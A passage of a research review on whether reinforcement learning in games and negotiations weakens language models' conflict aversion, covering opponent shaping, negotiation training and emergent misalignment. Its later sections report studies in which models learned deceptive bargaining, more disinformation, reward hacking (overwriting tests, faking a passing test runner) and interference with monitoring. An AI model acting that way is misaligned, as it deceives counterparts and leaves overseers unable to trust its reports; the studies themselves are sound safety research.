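Suppose that in round four, cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. Ordinary RL would make cooperation less likely. Piche and colleagues used *w* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With those values, if the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the first three rounds, the bracket is 2.44 and the new term is about +2.2. The total is about +1.2, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent's advantage was −1 in each of those rounds, the total is about −3.2, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary RL would.

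The calculation requires both players' advantages, so whoever runs the training must have access to both players' rewards, but the trained agent needs only what a player would normally see. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding one such term for each other agent.

Piche and colleagues also saved earlier versions of each agent and drew the opponent from these in half of the training games, so that an agent could not adapt only to its own latest version.

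### Reciprocity and its failures

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained Qwen agents played something close to tit-for-tat. They cooperated first, defected after a defection and went back to cooperating once the partner did. Against an agent that always defected, they lost only the first round. The results in the other two games, in average points per round, were:

| Partner | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: partner | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: partner |
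|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Always cooperative | 134 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

When paired with copies of themselves, the agents earned 109.8 in Split No-Comm, compared with 82.5 for pairs of greedy agents. Greedy partners gained only a small edge over them. But the agents exploited partners that always cooperated, so they had not learned to treat all cooperative partners fairly.

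Piche and colleagues then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it with ordinary RL, which had earlier produced greed in self-play and lies against GPT-OSS-120B. But the new agent learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent's retaliation made cooperation earn the most reward. Retaliators had the same effect in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations.

Without the new term, agents in the prisoner's dilemma earned 1.0 per round, the payoff of mutual defection, instead of 2.96. Payoffs in the other two games also fell back to about the greedy level, even though the agents were still playing against older versions of themselves. When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other games, where following the rule means judging what counts as a greedy claim or a lie.

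Two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy payoff of 82.5 in Split No-Comm, the other six must have averaged about 119, or 93% of the maximum. The method also failed with a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B. In Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model began to produce malformed text, although Piche and colleagues had not tuned the settings for it.

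The method was meant to encourage cooperation, but its results depended on *w*, the strength of the new term. When *w* was too small, agents became greedy. When it was too large, the method could reward mutual harm. Agents could score well on the new term by doing badly themselves, because a bad history and a bad outcome for the partner are both negative, so their product is positive.

Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In the repeated game, mutual cooperation backed by retaliation can be an equilibrium, but so is constant mutual defection. The added term would therefore not get two agents to cooperate once they had settled into always defecting, so a developer would have to start using it before then.

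### Partners and rules that make cooperation pay

Ordinary RL can also produce cooperation if the partners are varied enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, and had to infer from its partner's moves which kind it was facing. These agents learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that received a description of their partner at the start.

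Weis and colleagues' explanation is that varied partners force an agent to adapt during a game, which leaves it open to exploitation. A partner can make cooperation the agent's best available response while cooperating less in return. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and training then reinforces the cooperation. Earlier versions of the same language model, which Piche and colleagues used as opponents, may have been too alike to have this effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the varied-partner experiment with large language models.

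The rules of the game also affect how much models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and then changed the rules, for example by letting players sign contracts that transferred payments between them or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan both could inspect. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. The paper also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common, and under the new rules this selection increased cooperation. The simulation selected among finished models and did not train them, but it shows that pressure to earn more can support cooperation when the rules reward it.

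*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained with a collective reward and tested in a public-goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. When players could not punish free riders, contributions peaked at 81% of what players had, fell to 31% within the next 50 training steps, then partly recovered. Contributions stayed near the maximum throughout when punishment was available. As contributions fell in the game without punishment, the agents' reasoning included more mentions of the safety of a guaranteed payoff but no more mentions of self-interest, so caution, like greed, can undermine cooperation.

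### What the models had to lose

It is doubtful that the models had a settled disposition to avoid conflict before this training, so their drift to greed is not strong evidence against conflict aversion lasting. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players that pick A or B at random earn 2.25 points each on average, well above the greedy payoff of 1. A model could therefore start above the greedy level simply because it had no consistent strategy.

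Other work suggests that much of the cooperation in untrained play depends on wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three larger models cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the models answered without reasoning first. With the labels "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Even with the original labels, the larger models stopped cooperating when their partner was a smaller model that defected. If a disposition to cooperate depends on a particular word, it is more like a decision procedure than a value. Piche and colleagues had removed the words that would have triggered it.

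Ordinary training also does not seem to instil cooperation reliably. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight models at successive stages of training and found that post-training made them less cooperative in long repeated games, whereas Piche and colleagues credit careful post-training with giving language models human-like social norms. When the *Coopshift* models could see the last forty rounds of a public-goods game, the pretrained versions contributed 57–60% of the time, depending on the payoffs, and the final versions 31–42%. A longer visible history came with an extra decline in cooperation, most of which was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any RL.

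Cooperation rates in commercial models also show no sign of deliberate design. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive generations of OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's Flash models. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, all six models always defected when they played a dilemma only once under the original rules.

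The tendency that the models lost in Piche and colleagues' experiment was therefore a by-product of ordinary training, and it varied with the label, the game and the model. If developers deliberately trained a disposition across many kinds of dispute, it might start stronger and more consistent, but it would still be subject to the same reward.

### Greed that is costly but never ruinous

Mutual greed in these games counts as harmful conflict, but the harm is limited, since greedy pairs still earn about 65% of the maximum in Split No-Comm and 55% in Trust-and-Split. No talks break down, because the game always hands out everything that anyone claims. In the negotiation game from which Piche and colleagues developed Split No-Comm, players who fail to agree get nothing. Their version removes that risk, so every round gives the agents something to learn from, and no demand is large enough to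 make the negotiation fail.

A simple form of conflict aversion would serve an agent poorly in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent counts mutual defection as an extra loss of *k* points and considers only the current round. If *k* is more than 1, the agent cooperates with a partner that always defects, so it earns 0. Like the conflict-averse agent in Hawk–Dove, it still exploits a partner that always gives way.

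Garcia Segura and colleagues trained agents to play Chicken, a game in which each player either swerves or goes straight, and both suffer badly if neither swerves. When two agents trained against each other, all ten runs ended with one agent always swerving for 1 point and the other always going straight for 3. The agents learned from reward to avoid the crash, but one became submissive and the other aggressive. When one agent trained with the researchers' opponent-shaping method, which let it learn from how its partner changed over several rounds of training, it became the aggressive one every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained with the same method earned 3.96 points per round, while its partner earned 0.10.

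An agent that starts out averse to conflict seems likely to end up as the one that yields. Advantage Alignment protects against this by training agents to retaliate, but retaliation is itself a form of conflict. In Piche and colleagues' games, each side loses some points for a round or two. In the contract dispute between companies A and B, retaliating against a greedy offer would mean going to court, which is exactly what conflict aversion is meant to prevent. The update rule adds no special penalty for fighting, however destructive, so a developer who wanted an agent to hold back from ruinous punishment would have to add that restraint separately.

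In one experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues combined opponent shaping with a changed preference. They altered the shaping agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome, and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. Runs in this altered game still ended in mutual defection without shaping, but all runs with shaping ended in mutual cooperation. Rewarding the agent with the sum of both players' points instead shifted the equilibrium to one in which it cooperated while its partner defected. The preference for mutual cooperation was part of the reward throughout training, so the experiment does not test whether such a preference would last if later rewards left it out.

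## Agents rewarded for winning negotiations

The greedy agents in Piche and colleagues' experiment could not end up with nothing, because the game awarded something for every claim. In most negotiations, an agent that asks for too much may get no deal. Several groups now use RL to train language models for such negotiations, mainly because ordinary assistants bargain badly. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that friendly, helpful models tend to reveal their user's private limits and give way at the first sign of resistance. Their training method, SocialRL, greatly raised a small model's negotiation scores. Scores can rise for several reasons, though, and only some of them involve a loss of conflict aversion.

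### Firmness and conflict-proneness

In the contract dispute, A's agent could bargain firmly by answering B's $400 offer with a request for $500, while staying ready to settle for $400. It could also refuse anything below $600 and let the case go to court, or threaten to cut off a supplier it shares with B. Letting talks fail and making threats are signs of conflict-proneness, but firm bargaining isn't, since a conflict-averse agent also turns down bad offers.

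Negotiation scores often combine how frequently an agent reaches a deal with how much it gets from each one. If failed talks earn nothing, an agent's average score is its deal rate multiplied by its average share of the gains in completed deals. An agent that always reaches a deal and takes half scores 0.5. If it learns to take 80% and loses 30% of its deals, its score rises to 0.56, although the two sides together lose 30% of what they could have gained. RL on this score would favour the tougher approach as long as more than 62.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. As in the Hawk–Dove game, the agent's reward includes its own losses from conflict but not its partner's.

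### What SocialRL trained

Hua and colleagues trained a separate version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of six tasks. Two players divide a set of items in Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, and haggle over a price in Craigslist and Marketplace. Job Interview covers five terms of an employment contract, and in Calendar an assistant arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times.

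The model received one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each conversation. In the price games, this was its share of the bargaining range. In the division games and Job Interview, the reward followed a curve that rose fastest around a reference deal chosen to be fair and efficient. Talks that timed out or broke down earned zero, but in games with an explicit option to walk away, the model kept that option's value. Hua and colleagues give little detail about the training partners. They tested their combined models against three opponents.

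The scores below show how each version did on its own task and how versions trained on the other five tasks did on it.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on this task | Trained on another task (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.56–0.61 |
| CaSiNo | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Craigslist | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.17–0.50 |
| Job Interview | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.31–0.48 |
| Calendar | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.27–0.37 |
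| Marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.15–0.49 |

Training on a task raised the score on that task from 0.39 to 0.62 on average, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.61) but below GPT-5.5 (0.71). Skill carried over mainly between similar tasks. For example, Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score to 0.49, while Calendar training lowered the Craigslist score to 0.17.

Hua and colleagues also trained individual models on all six tasks, one after another. One model trained on Job Interview first and ended with a score of 0.47 on that task, about the same as the untrained model. When Job Interview came last, the final score was 0.54. None of the later stages rewarded bad job negotiation, so a skill can apparently fade even if later training does not oppose it. Skills may be easier to lose than values, however.

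### Firmer bargaining, with fewer or more failed talks

The trained models became firmer negotiators. In Marketplace, the untrained buyer opened at 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed its limit. In one Craigslist negotiation over an item listed at $275, the untrained buyer offered its target of $209 but paid the full $275. The trained buyer started at $150, rejected $250 and paid $190.

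Some of the new tactics were dishonest. The game didn't give Craigslist buyers the prices of comparable items, but they learned to cite such prices anyway and made some of them up. These claims became common during supervised fine-tuning, before RL began.

In Deal-or-No-Deal, the model was firmer after RL, and its rate of failed talks fell from 4.5% with supervised fine-tuning alone to 0.5%. Before RL, it sometimes repeated almost the same proposal until its partner walked away, but afterwards it was better at choosing when to counter and when to accept. In a separate experiment without RL, Hua and colleagues found that models better at predicting a partner's next move also negotiated better, while skill at working out what the partner wanted made little difference. An agent that can predict when its partner will give way can be firm without making the partner walk away.

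In Calendar, the trained model arranged a meeting in 74% of conversations, compared with 92% for a version trained on Marketplace, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in for the model before Calendar training. The reward partly explains the drop. Failing to arrange a meeting scored zero, but so did agreeing to the other person's favourite time, so the model lost no reward by refusing that time. If failed talks count among the zero scores, meetings worth nothing to the user fell from 55% of conversations to 9%, while failed talks rose from 8% to 26%. Both people always had some free time in common, so the failed talks could have produced meetings that suited both.

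Hua and colleagues say the untrained model often treated agreement as valuable in itself. If so, Calendar training weakened something close to conflict aversion. But the untrained model also gave up nearly everything when challenged, which looks more like submissiveness. Comparing agreement rates before and after training cannot show which of the two the training weakened.

### Sellers that lost deals and still earned more

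*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives clearer evidence that RL can make negotiations fail more often. In each round, a buyer and a seller both send a message and name a price, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's price. The buyer always values the item more than the seller does, so every failed negotiation wastes a possible gain. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward equal to its share of that gain, and zero if there was no deal.

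The model trained as a seller against a fixed, untrained buyer that did not know the seller's lowest acceptable price. The share of talks ending in a deal fell by 13 percentage points with one RL algorithm and 28 with another. The seller still earned more overall because it got much higher prices in the deals it made. With the second algorithm, the average price was slightly above the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so on average the buyer lost money by agreeing.

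The trained seller also became less honest, although the reward included no term for deception. Its honesty rating from a language-model judge fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the algorithm. In a test where the seller did not know the buyer's limit, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and let the two sides exchange only prices. The trained seller's deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%, because its prices were so aggressive that it could rarely close a deal without persuasion.

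Training both roles together did not fix this. In one version, where a single model played both buyer and seller, the deal rate fell from 90% to 83% and prices moved in the seller's favour. *IB-RL* (2026) points out, in discussing self-play, that updating a shared model for one role also changes how it plays the other.

### A temporary deadlock

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen buyer against a fixed copy of the original model, which played the seller and could not sell below cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the possible gain if it made a deal, zero if talks failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget. During training, the share of talks that ended in a deal fell for a while and then recovered.

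Over the first 12 training steps, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Between steps 12 and 20, these offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and deals recovered. After step 30 it became aggressive again, but its deal rate stayed at about 90% because it had gotten better at keeping sellers talking.

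In the final tests, the trained buyer closed 92% of the deals that could benefit both sides and captured 84% of the gain in them. The untrained model closed 73% and captured 24%. Deals rose partly because the trained buyer obeyed the budget rule, since an offer above budget ended the conversation.

A developer who stopped training during the deadlock would have concluded that RL made the buyer more conflict-prone, but the later recovery suggests that the buyer had misjudged how far it could push this seller. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller not used in its training, the trained buyer reached a deal 75% of the time, compared with 91% for an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer, but it earned more than twice as much reward. What it learned about how hard to push seems to have been partly specific to the seller it trained against.

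### Learning from partners that refuse

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that what a negotiating agent learns depends heavily on its training partner. They trained small neural networks, much simpler than today's language models, to play Deal-or-No-Deal. A model trained to imitate human negotiations, about 80% of which had ended in agreement, tended to accept even terrible offers. An RL agent trained against that model learned to demand a lot and had little chance to learn that a partner might refuse.

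Chawla and colleagues then varied the reward and the training partner. A "selfish" agent was rewarded only for its own points, while a "fair" agent also lost 0.75 points for every point of difference between the two players' scores. Each agent trained against the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent, and both sides got nothing if a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people.

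| Agent's reward | Training partner | Talks with people that failed | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | Any of the three | 5.2–6.0% | 5.80–6.04 | 5.59–5.87 |

Selfish agents did learn to compromise when they faced a stubborn partner. They took slightly less in each completed deal than the other selfish agents, but they failed to reach a deal far less often and got better at finding splits that suited both sides. The differences in the agents' own points were not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at those points would have missed most of the effect.

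All of these agents scored zero when talks failed. This had little effect on selfish agents trained with soft partners, because their talks rarely failed during training. When two copies of the selfish agent trained against the imitation model negotiated with each other, they averaged a combined 2.2 points overall and 12.7 when they reached a deal, so about five in six of their negotiations must have failed. Two copies of the agent trained against a selfish partner reached a deal about 80% of the time.

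Like an agent trained against retaliators in the Hawk–Dove game, the selfish agent could learn restraint without valuing it. Further training against soft partners might well undo that restraint. Chawla and colleagues did not test this. They tried training an agent against varied partners, but learning became unstable.

### Rewarding a joint solution

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model opposing concerns, such as patient confidentiality and justice for an innocent prisoner, and asked them to agree on what a therapist should do about a client's confession. One copy learned, while the other stayed fixed during each conversation and was then updated to match the learner's latest version.

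If the copies agreed within seven turns, the learner wrote up their solution, and another language model scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a broad standard that covers knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failure to agree earned zero. Neither side could raise the reward by beating the other, because the score was for the joint solution. Training reinforced what the learner said during the conversation and did not directly train the final write-up.

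The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%. A separate judge preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 57% of decided comparisons when both models used their most likely wording, and in 63% when the wording was sampled at random. The 57% figure varied by about ten points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. A model trained towards the same standard without negotiating lost to the original in about 60% of comparisons. Negotiating may therefore have helped, but Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test each part of their method separately.

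The trained model also needed 21–25% fewer rounds to agree. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement could mean one side compromised too early. They did not measure how well each solution served the two original concerns, so the result cannot show whether the model got better at resolving conflicts while remaining firm or just became more agreeable.

### How the design changes the result

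| Study | Reward | Training partner | Measured firmness? | Measured failed talks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Individual | Little detail given | Yes | Yes, in some tasks |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Individual | Fixed, or a copy that also learned | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual | Fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Chawla and colleagues | Individual, or individual with a fairness penalty | Fixed | Partly, through points in completed deals | Yes |
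| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | Shared | A regularly updated copy | No | Yes |

A penalty for failed talks can teach an agent restraint, but only if its partners sometimes refuse. The penalty must also be large compared with the value of the deals on offer, and it was not when a Calendar user faced a worthless meeting time. If the partners are fixed, the agent can learn how far to push them. Partners that also learn can remove that advantage, but they do not guarantee more agreement, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues' self-play shows. A shared reward removes the incentive to win at the partner's expense, so it is a poor test of whether conflict aversion survives competition.

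The scale of the reward also matters. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ranked 16 attempts at the same negotiation and trained on the ranks, which discards how much worse a failed negotiation was than a successful one. Suppose company B offers company A $400 to settle. A can hold out for $600, which works 60% of the time and otherwise leads to a lawsuit that leaves A with nothing. Holding out earns $360 on average, less than B's offer, so ordinary RL would favour settling. But holding out beats settling in 60% of comparisons, so training on ranks would favour holding out. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the ranks from their buyer training, the effects on price and honesty weakened but did not disappear.

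Hua and colleagues' reward curve can similarly encourage risk. If the reference deal gives an agent 60% of its maximum payoff, risking that deal for a chance at 80% raises its expected reward if the gamble succeeds more than 66% of the time. If the reward were proportional to the agent's payoff, the gamble would have to succeed more than 75% of the time.

### Threats remain untested

None of these studies measured whether training made agents more willing to threaten. Hua and colleagues came closest by counting messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable". In Job Interview, the share of such messages rose from 2% to 43%. In Deal-or-No-Deal, supervised fine-tuning raised it from 2% to 23%, and RL brought it back to 2%.

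A final offer is at most a threat to leave, and it may be a bluff. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but said it could go no higher than $30, and the seller accepted. Liu and colleagues also tested buyers against sellers instructed to insult and threaten them. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.13 for GPT-5.4, so it was harder to intimidate. Those sellers could do nothing worse than refuse to sell, but if a seller could carry out a damaging threat, the same firmness could lead to a destructive fight.

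An experimenter could test for this by giving both sides an option that harms them both, like the lawsuit, and recording how often a trained agent threatens to use it, carries out the threat or provokes its partner into using it.

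## Whether training to win one contest changes behaviour elsewhere

Most of the experiments on games and negotiations tested agents on the same task they were trained on, so they cannot show whether competitive training weakens a disposition in general or only on that task. Piche and colleagues' models, for example, played greedily in the games that rewarded greed. Hua and colleagues tested their models on other tasks, but they measured negotiating skill, which may transfer differently from a disposition.

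### From the prisoner's dilemma to other social choices

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, tested whether training a language model on one game changes its behaviour elsewhere. They had the model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative partner and used RL to reward it for its own score, and it learned to defect. They then compared its answers on three tests from research on human social behaviour with those of the model before RL.

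- In the Dictator Game, as *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes it, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a passive recipient. The recipient cannot retaliate, so giving has no strategic benefit.
- Social Value Orientation measures how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's. A typical question might offer $50 each, $60 for oneself and $30 for the other person, or $50 for oneself and $10 for the other person. A prosocial person picks the equal split and an individualist picks the $60. A competitive person picks the last option, giving up $10 to get further ahead.
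- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements about themselves. The admiration part covers feeling special, and the rivalry part covers looking down on others and wanting rivals to fail.

The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. Jiao and colleagues conclude that narrow RL can change a model's social preferences outside the task it was trained on.

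This is the closest evidence for erosion, but greater selfishness is not the same as less conflict aversion. None of the three tests includes a fight, and an individualist has no wish to harm anyone. In the contract dispute, holding out raises A's average payoff by $40 and lowers B's by $280. Suppose A's agent has a conflict aversion of *c* and also values each of B's dollars at *w* dollars. The advantage of holding out is then

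40 − 0.4*c* − 280*w*.

An agent with no conflict aversion (*c* = 0) but some concern for B (*w* = 0.2) settles, because it values holding out at $16 less than settling. If training on another game lowers *w* to 0.1, the agent values holding out at $12 more than settling and risks the lawsuit, even though *c* has not changed. An agent with *c* = 150 would settle even if it stopped caring about B. Jiao and colleagues' result is therefore most worrying if a model avoids conflict mainly because it cares about the other side.

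An experimenter could separate the two by having an insurer guarantee B the same total whatever A's agent does. B would then lose nothing if A's agent held out, so only *c* could make the agent settle.

The model may also have learned a superficial rule, such as "take the option that gives me the most", rather than a preference. That rule would make it look selfish on both the Dictator Game and Social Value Orientation, because they present choices between payoffs, as the prisoner's dilemma does. The questionnaire has no payoffs, so it is a more informative test, but it measures how the model describes itself rather than how it behaves.

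Training on the iterated prisoner's dilemma can also improve behaviour in other games. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) added moral rewards to the game, some for the agent's actions and others for their consequences. Some moral strategies carried over to several other games with simple payoff tables, and the same kind of training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. These games are closely related, so the result does not show how a model would behave in an ordinary dispute.

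### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a different kind of competition, in which models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography.

El and Zou trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the version that lost the vote and trains the model to imitate the winning version, including the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Neither is standard RL, because neither directly trains the model to avoid losing versions.

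In the paper's headline figures, a 6.3% increase in sales accompanies a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share accompanies 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement accompanies 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The sales, vote share and engagement figures are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head votes, not growth in actual sales or engagement. The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. For instance, the 6.3% comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama with text feedback.

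The table groups results by run. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50%. The other rows give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.4% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
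| Elections: gain | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism | 26.7% → 30.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 24.5% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: gain | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.0% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Harmful encouragement | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.2% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

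Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay faithful to the facts. Some of the increases were tiny, such as the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, from roughly 17 posts before training to 49 after. In this test, "disinformation" meant any number that did not appear in the source material.

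Competitive success and harmful content often rose together, but not always. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. When El and Zou described the audience by demographics instead of biographies, every trained model still beat its original version, but harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons.

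El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, but only within the task each had trained on, so their results don't show whether the models became less honest in general (erosion) or only in that task (narrowing). They do show that training for competitive success can weaken a trait that isn't part of the reward. However, that trait was honesty, not conflict aversion, and the contest gave a model no way to harm its rival or cause a damaging breakdown.

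### Emergent misalignment

The strongest examples of narrow training with broad effects involve no competition. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier work in which the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave dangerous advice, praised Nazis and expressed a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

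Some of the behaviour that emerges is close to what conflict aversion should prevent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

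One explanation is that a model learns from its training text which traits often go together in people. Fine-tuning on one bad trait then makes the model more likely to show the traits that accompany it. Training a model to play a game ruthlessly could have the same effect. Nishina and Yokota (2024) cite research in which people with stronger psychopathic traits consistently defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Text about such people might lead a model to associate defection with a hostile character.

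Training on harmless behaviour can also cause misalignment elsewhere. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment after training models to express unpopular tastes, and further tests traced it to the tastes' unpopularity. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, found that 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. These rates are similar to some that other researchers have reported after training on malicious data. Training a model to bargain hard might therefore change its behaviour elsewhere, even though hard bargaining is legal and common.

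Emergent misalignment is far from universal, however. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared late in training, after models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping early. Most of the negotiation and game experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. If competitive training follows the same pattern, those experiments may underestimate how far its effects spread in the largest models.

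Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after accounting for model size. They caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

A model may also learn a broad change more easily than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn to give bad advice in only one area, but that behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. The researchers got the narrow version by adding a KL penalty on changes in other areas. In the contract dispute, a model may similarly learn "hold out whenever it's advantageous" more easily than "hold out whenever it's advantageous, but only over contracts".

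### When RL does the training

Most of this work used supervised fine-tuning, often on another model's responses. With RL, the results are more mixed.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used RL to reward reasoning models for giving incorrect answers in narrow areas. The models became misaligned in many other areas too. Models without safety training deteriorated substantially more than those with it, the opposite of what Schreiber and Goldstein found with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL because RL can reinforce only what the model already produces. If they are right, conflict aversion instilled before competitive RL could limit how far misalignment spreads.

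Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model hints on how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real RL environments. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts then fixed its behaviour in chat-style tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions itself.

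Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared only in some runs and was usually rare. The main exception was a test where a model could frame a colleague.

GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 (a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) changed even less outside their training after RL on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable graders. They learned many ways to cheat, such as overwriting the tests or printing the expected answers. GPT-OSS-120B also replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models did cheat more often on tasks outside their training, including a match against a strong chess engine. The increase was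 largest on tasks that resembled the training or had an obvious way to score.

On six tests of wider misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both trained models scored close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before training. Telling GPT-OSS-120B during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, unsafe model did not make the misconduct spread either. Both models could still become broadly misaligned, and did so after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples.

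### Why some effects spread and others stay local

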